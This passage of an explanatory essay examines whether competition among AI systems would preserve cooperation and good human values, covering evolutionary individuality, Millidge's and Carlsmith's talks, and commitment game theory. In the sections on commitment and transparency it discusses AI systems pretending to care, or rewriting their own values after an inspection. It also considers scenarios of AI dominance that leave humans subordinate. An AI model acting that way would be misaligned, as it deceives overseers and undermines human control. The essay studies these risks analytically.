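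In a 2025 article, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg considered an AI that doesn't reproduce. They described a global system that spreads through human institutions and lasts because it coordinates people well (reprinted in Bownds 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). People who fitted in with it might do better than those who didn't. But a single system that leaves no offspring would provide no population of human–AI unions for selection to act on. Rainey's 2026 paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, acknowledges this and treats such a system as something that could at most help a transition along.

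The 2026 paper suggests a faster route through businesses. Firms compete but rarely leave offspring. If a firm's knowledge, training methods and decisions were built into an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff, creating a daughter firm that resembled its parent. Firms could then evolve as units, and each would tend to keep the employees who complied with its AI. But the staff would not share the firm's reproductive fate. A successful firm could produce a hundred daughter firms without its employees having any more children, and it could replace those employees at any time, so they would have much less protection than mitochondria have.

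The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises Rainey and Hochberg's idea that in a true union, humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more stable forms of organisation. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) adds that the two biologists want people to steer the process to keep human agency. Rainey warns in a later paper that humans could end up in an essential but subordinate role, and that having created AI would not protect them.

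None of this is a forecast. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey's paper sets out how to recognise a transition and does not predict one. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a union that reproduced as a unit would need further organisation to think as one. People inside it could therefore still have their own thoughts and wishes, and could mind being subordinate.

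### Ravens, chickens and mitochondria

Wild animals are the obvious precedent for people who are no use to AI systems. Humans seldom set out to harm ravens, and ravens do well enough, but many other species have lost their habitat to farms and cities that people built for unrelated reasons. Wild mammals now make up only about 4 per cent of all mammals by weight. The comparison is too gloomy in that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, own property and influence how AI systems develop. It is also too hopeful, because humans need breathable air and working ecosystems, which gives them selfish reasons to leave some of nature intact that machines might not share.

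Domestic animals show what can happen to a weaker species that remains useful. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than their wild ancestors ever numbered, so they have done very well by the measure of fitness. Yet most live briefly in crowded sheds, because that is the cheapest way to produce meat and eggs. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that humans rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. Dogs fare better, but largely because people enjoy their company, and AI systems would have a comparable fondness for humans only if training gave them one. The main difference is that humans are still designing AI, whereas chickens and dogs never had any say in designing humans.

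Mitochondria seem the most secure of the three, because the cell normally can't live without them. They still copy their own DNA, but Rainey (2023) calls them in essence subservient to the cell. Humans would have the same security only if AI systems could not replace what humans supply. Reproduction is a weak basis for that security, because AI systems don't need human children to copy themselves. Energy isn't much better, since humans supply it by running power stations, which robots may learn to do. Even mitochondria can be lost entirely, as happened in a single-celled organism found in the guts of chinchillas after it acquired bacterial genes that do the one job it still needed them for.

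## Whether selection for cooperation preserves what people value

A secure place among cooperating AI systems would not guarantee a future worth living in. The fifth premise of the evolutionary reply is that what selection preserves is worth having, and testing it means keeping three possible outcomes apart:

- *Cooperation survives.* Agents go on paying costs to benefit one another.
- *Recognisable values survive.* The agents also have motives that people know from their own lives, such as affection, loyalty or anger at cheats.
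- *Good values survive.* The agents want, and bring about, things that people have reason to care about, such as conscious lives that go well and protection for the weak.

Yeast cells cooperate without motives when some die to release a new cluster. Turkana warriors on a cattle raid have recognisable motives, including courage and loyalty, but the people they rob would not call the result good. Evidence that yeast, bees or language models come to cooperate therefore shows only that cooperation can survive competition. The fifth premise also requires that cooperation bring recognisable values and that those values be good.

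### Why competition might produce human values

Beren Millidge's December 2025 talk in San Diego is the fullest recent argument that cooperation and human values go together. He considers a future with perhaps trillions of competing AI systems and no single ruler. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* suggests that such competition would strip away every value except the pursuit of power. Millidge doubts this because fierce competition has not made living things all alike.

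Plankton, for example, compete for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one species has replaced the rest. One reason is that energy is limited, so an organism that is good at one thing tends to be worse at another. Another is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Suppose a species grows 10 per cent faster than its rivals when it is rare, but loses 1 percentage point of that advantage to specialised parasites for every 5 per cent of the population it makes up. Its share stops growing when it reaches half the population.

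The diversity of plankton is a good answer to the fear that competition makes everything the same, but it is weak evidence that competition preserves what people value. An ocean with a thousand species of plankton may contain no feelings at all, and Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values.

Humans evolved under fierce competition and still have values. Millidge argues that affection and friendship give people allies who will help them in trouble, that curiosity and play make them explore, and that anger makes them punish cheats. Millidge defends even envy, because it turns people against anyone becoming too powerful to need others' cooperation.

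An experiment on punishment is consistent with the point about anger. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) varied whether most of a player's partners cooperated or defected in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. Players were much more likely to punish a defector when most partners cooperated than a cooperator when most partners defected, so they were punishing people mainly for defecting and much less for departing from the majority.

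Societies then built more abstract values, such as duty and justice, on top of these drives. Millidge regards a rule like "thou shalt not steal" as a summary of game theory. Stealing usually provokes retaliation, and a simple rule saves people from working out the exceptions. Liberalism lets people who disagree about religion or politics work together, and Millidge credits it with helping liberal societies outcompete most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

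AI systems would face the same problems of trust and cheating, so they might arrive at similar solutions, much as birds and bats separately evolved wings. Current language models also start with a good understanding of human values, because they learn from text that is full of them. But this understanding doesn't guarantee that a system will be kind, since a swindler understands kindness too.

### The conditions and how AI systems might break them

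Millidge does not expect these values to evolve everywhere. The talk lists six conditions that favour them, and Millidge questions how far AI systems would meet those conditions.

| Condition | Why it favours human-like values | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Roughly equal power** | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One system might become stronger than all the others |
| **Positive-sum dealings** | Both sides gain by trading | Systems with one fixed goal each may have little to trade |
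| **Memory and reputation** | Cheats lose future partners | Systems may remember far more than people do |
| **Communication** | Agents can negotiate | Systems may share thoughts directly, or merge |
| **Limited computation** | Agents rely on general rules | Systems may be able to calculate each case |
| **Cheating remains possible** | Honesty and anger at cheats are useful | Systems may be able to read one another's minds |

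Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined. If the strongest of five systems holds 30 per cent of all power, the other four can restrain it by combining their 70 per cent. If it grows to 60 per cent, they no longer can, and it has much less reason to cooperate.

AI systems may be better than people at remembering, communicating and monitoring. A person who behaved badly 60 years ago can count on others having forgotten, but an AI system might not be able to. Ancient rulers had to send out generals who might rebel, whereas an AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge therefore thinks AI systems might cooperate far more than humans do.

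But the same abilities remove the reasons for having human values. People don't need a commitment to honesty if nobody can lie, or anger at cheats if nobody can cheat. Millidge says that a world without defection might be a kind of utopia, but that many human values would disappear from it. Cooperation could therefore become more reliable while recognisable values became rarer.

Millidge worries that a system devoted to paper clips and one devoted to staplers would have little to offer each other. In the discussion under *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a commenter points out that two such systems could merge into one that pursues both goals in proportion to their bargaining power.

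Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and the paper-clip system has 99 per cent of the bargaining power while a system that wants staples has 1 per cent. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources and they would split the rest in the same proportion, they would get 89.1 and 0.9 units. Merging gives them 99 and 1, so both gain by cooperating fully, even though they use all the resources to make paper clips and staples.

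Millidge hopes that a merged mind would have broader values than this, because it would have to attract others to join, as liberal societies did. This is reasonable if the others are numerous and want different things. But the merged mind would only need to appeal to those with something to bargain with, and humans might not be among them.

### Caring about a friend and cooperating while it pays

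Another commenter on Millidge's talk objects that caring about a friend for the friend's own sake is very different from acting like a friend because it is useful. People easily drop habits they adopted because they were useful. A child learns to ask a parent for a lift but stops after growing up, and people switch appointment calendars as soon as someone shows them one that works better.

If this is right, limited computation protects values less than Millidge suggests. An agent can notice that a rule of thumb has stopped working without superhuman intelligence. One that recalculates every time would betray an ally as soon as betrayal benefited it, and one that cooperated out of habit might take only a little longer. The commenter doesn't count either agent's cooperation as real friendship.

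This objection shows that cooperation doesn't automatically amount to friendship, but not that selection cannot produce real friendship. Human affection is genuine, and selection helped to produce it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) offered a reason why selection would favour agents who care over agents who calculate, known as the commitment argument. Blushing when one lies is embarrassing at the time, but people known to blush have a great advantage in situations that require trust.

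Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, illustrate the argument with a game about friendship. Each of two players is either lucky and gets 3, or unlucky and gets 0. If only one is lucky, that player can share, which leaves both with 2. Sharing therefore costs the lucky player 1 and gives the other 2. If each player is lucky half of the time, independently of the other, their average payoffs are:

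| | Partner shares | Partner never shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shares** | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| **Player never shares** | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Two players who always share do better than two who never do. But once they know who was lucky, the lucky player does better by keeping everything, and if they play only once, there is no later round to give that player a reason to share. A calculating agent would therefore keep the 3, and anyone who foresaw this would look for another friend. Someone who cares about the other player will share anyway. If others can recognise this, they will choose that person as a friend, and caring becomes an advantage.

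Pretending to care is better still, as long as nobody notices. Suppose that a fraction p of the population cares, that partners meet at random, and that those who care share only with partners they believe also care. They judge any partner correctly with probability a, which is above one-half. Caring then pays better than pretending if

p > (1 − a)/(2a − 1).

The commitment argument depends on how well people can detect insincerity. If they can do so with 90 per cent accuracy, caring does better than pretending once more than one person in eight cares. At 75 per cent accuracy, more than half must already care, and at two-thirds or less, pretending always does better.

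The evidence on detection is mixed. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a study in which people guessed from photographs, better than chance, who had rejected an unfair offer. But *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that people in a conversation could not tell whether the other person would defect. Outside observers could, though probably not accurately enough for cooperation in single encounters to evolve. People know their friends much better than strangers, so they are probably more accurate with friends, where accuracy matters most. However, friends also meet repeatedly, so reciprocity could explain much of their cooperation without commitment.

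Human commitment to cooperation is also incomplete. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a game show in which contestants could share a prize or try to take all of it. Contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* finds that extreme time pressure favours self-regarding choices, whereas a reflex for kindness should make people in a hurry kinder.

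Promises seem to strengthen commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment in which one player could keep 60 kronor or invest it, turning it into 100. The second player then proposed how to divide the 100, and the first could accept or reject. Few people would invest if they expected to be offered less than 60. When the second player could make promises beforehand, more people invested, and the second players kept their promises.

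Selection for commitment can favour vengeance and extortion as well as sincere friendship, and all three are recognisably human. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to divide 4 euros, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who accepts any positive offer can expect 1 euro at most. Someone known to reject anything less than 3 can get 3, because the proposer would rather keep 1 than nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen compare this with mafia bosses who destroy businesses that don't pay enough protection money. Carrying out the threat is costly, but a reputation for doing so brings in more money.

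### When minds are transparent

If AI systems could read one another's minds, caring would spread more easily, because they could tell it from pretending almost perfectly. At 99 per cent accuracy, caring does better than pretending when at least about one agent in a hundred cares. But mind-reading would also make caring less necessary.

An agent without feelings could show others code that makes it share with any partner whose code does the same. If it could also prove that it cannot change this code later, it would be as trustworthy as a loving friend. A purely calculating agent would accept this restriction before it knew its luck, because 1.75 is more than 1.5. It would still need to commit itself, but it could do so without affection.

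Strong enough enforcement makes even commitment unnecessary. If a lucky player is certain to lose more than 1 for refusing to share, calculation alone is enough to make that player share.

Agents guided by emotion outcompete those guided by calculation where there is no better way to make binding commitments, and where others can recognise real feeling and give better treatment to those who have it. Humans evolved under roughly these conditions, before they had courts or written contracts. AI systems might have ways to bind themselves that are more reliable and take fewer resources.

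Transparency could still be insufficient if a system can rewrite itself after an inspection. It might care about its partner when inspected, then remove that feeling when sharing requires a larger sacrifice. An attachment that was hard to remove would then be valuable, but so would a secure lock on the code. Selection for trustworthiness would favor the attachment only if it worked better or used fewer resources.

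### Values that are recognisable but not good

Even if AI systems evolve something like friendship, it might resemble human friendship only loosely. One commenter under Millidge's talk imagines other tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from human ones as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs are for walking, but that function doesn't determine exactly what they look like.

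Another commenter applies the point to affection, which could range from merely associating certain companions with food to enjoying a friend's company, responding to the friend's feelings and wanting the friend to do well. Either could help keep a partnership together, so selection for stable partnerships does not guarantee the richer kind.

The resemblance might also be only in behaviour. A third commenter can imagine an economy of machines with trust, reputations, coalitions and even a kind of play, but sees no good reason to expect it to include humans or any beings with experiences. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but hardly anyone cares about a company for its own sake, and the commenter says a world containing only companies "would be a dead one".

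Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about markets, which serve the preferences of whoever can pay. Two unconscious systems, one making staples and the other paper clips, could trade and both benefit greatly. That outcome is good only if satisfying any preference is good, even when whoever has it can't feel anything.

Alexander thinks that slack, meaning spare resources, helps to protect values. Millidge replies that freedom from competition mostly produces random drift, and that most drift leads to strange things that people don't value either. A commenter agrees with Millidge about slack but thinks that competition is no better, since no natural force systematically produces goodness. The commenter calls this view "deep atheism", Carlsmith's term in *Deep atheism and AI risk* for a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence on its own.

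Millidge mostly agrees with this, but says that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, without always or systematically doing so. Cooperation may be a common result of competition, but it need not include humans or lead to values that people consider good.

Even with this concession, the talk is strong evidence against the claim that competition must destroy all values, since human values are a counterexample. But one favourable case cannot show how often competition turns out this way, and only beings who already had values could ask the question. Bostrom made the same point about planets where life died out early.

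### Disadvantages built into good values

In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, Carlsmith asks whether goodness can compete. He distinguishes the work that agents do from the values that direct it, as when parents' values direct the work of a guard they hire to protect their children. Carlsmith expects human work to become uncompetitive in nearly every field, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked to promote them.

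Enforceable agreements could remove some of the harms of competition, such as those of an arms race. Better technology for making and checking promises would help, and the evidence about cooperation is most reassuring on this point.

Other disadvantages come from the content of good values, and agreement may not remove them. Carlsmith examines them with AI researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources. Under this assumption, someone who wants to create happy lives could compete exactly as a paper-clip maker does and differ only in how they finally use the resources.

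The assumption fails if good values rule out the winning strategy. A good agent might refuse to lie, or to run factories whose workers suffer. It might have to protect fragile humans when its rivals don't, or lose time questioning whether its plans are right. The extreme case is a rival like Carlsmith's "locusts", which care only about consuming and expanding.

The effect of such a handicap depends on the form of competition. When agents compete by copying themselves, even a 1 per cent advantage compounds until the slower kind has almost disappeared. But if two civilisations spread through empty space and one travels 1 per cent faster, it reaches only about 3 per cent more space in the same time. As long as each can defend the space it reaches first, the slower one keeps nearly its full share.

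A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence would be easier than attack in space. On that view, leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. Others in the discussion question the estimate, partly because some weapons might destroy everything without capturing anything. Nobody knows enough about such conflicts to rely much on any estimate, but how far competition can erode values depends a great deal on whether defence is easier.

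Carlsmith also admits that his test is somewhat unfair to goodness, because he can choose its most dangerous rival from all possible value systems. Some bad agents would have handicaps too, and locusts might never arise. He still thinks selection may make agents more like locusts, since an agent that values growth for its own sake has fewer reasons to stop growing.

The success of liberal societies is some evidence that good values can compete, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers only about a century and a small share of possible political systems. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, summarises another talk on how liberal societies could lose their advantage. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so a seemingly harmless technology can reduce welfare by making worse institutions more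 competitive.

For example, suppose free societies produce 110 units for every 100 that coercive ones produce, because people work better at jobs they have chosen. Then a cheap device for supervising workers raises production in coercive societies to 120 and leaves it at 110 in free ones. Competition now favours coercion, although nobody designed the device for that purpose and people may cooperate just as reliably as before.

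### What might survive among locusts

Even a world of locusts might have some value. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and compete with one another, so knowledge would probably keep growing. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem. Carlsmith raises these possibilities because he thinks people dismiss such futures too quickly.

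Carlsmith is less hopeful about kindness. Cooperation might make the locusts considerate towards partners who could help or harm them, but it gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. If they were conscious, they might also suffer. He compares the prospect to nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying. Neither the survival of cooperation nor the survival of consciousness therefore guarantees goodness.

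He concludes that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least with locust-like agents. These limits might include a ban on creating such agents, or restrictions on reproduction and the settlement of space. He finds such measures frightening, since an authority strong enough to enforce them could become a tyranny or stop all further learning. The measures could also fail, because competition inside the authority might bring back the same pressures.

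Millidge suggests a less centralised safeguard, which is to give as many AI systems as possible values that are good for people. The systems' values could differ, as long as they overlapped enough to give the systems strong reasons to unite against anyone who built a paper-clip maker. This would be safer than relying on evolution to produce good values, because people would instil them at the start and selection would only have to preserve them. But second-order free riders could weaken this coalition too, so it would have to police its own members as well as its enemies, and could keep its values only as long as that policing worked.
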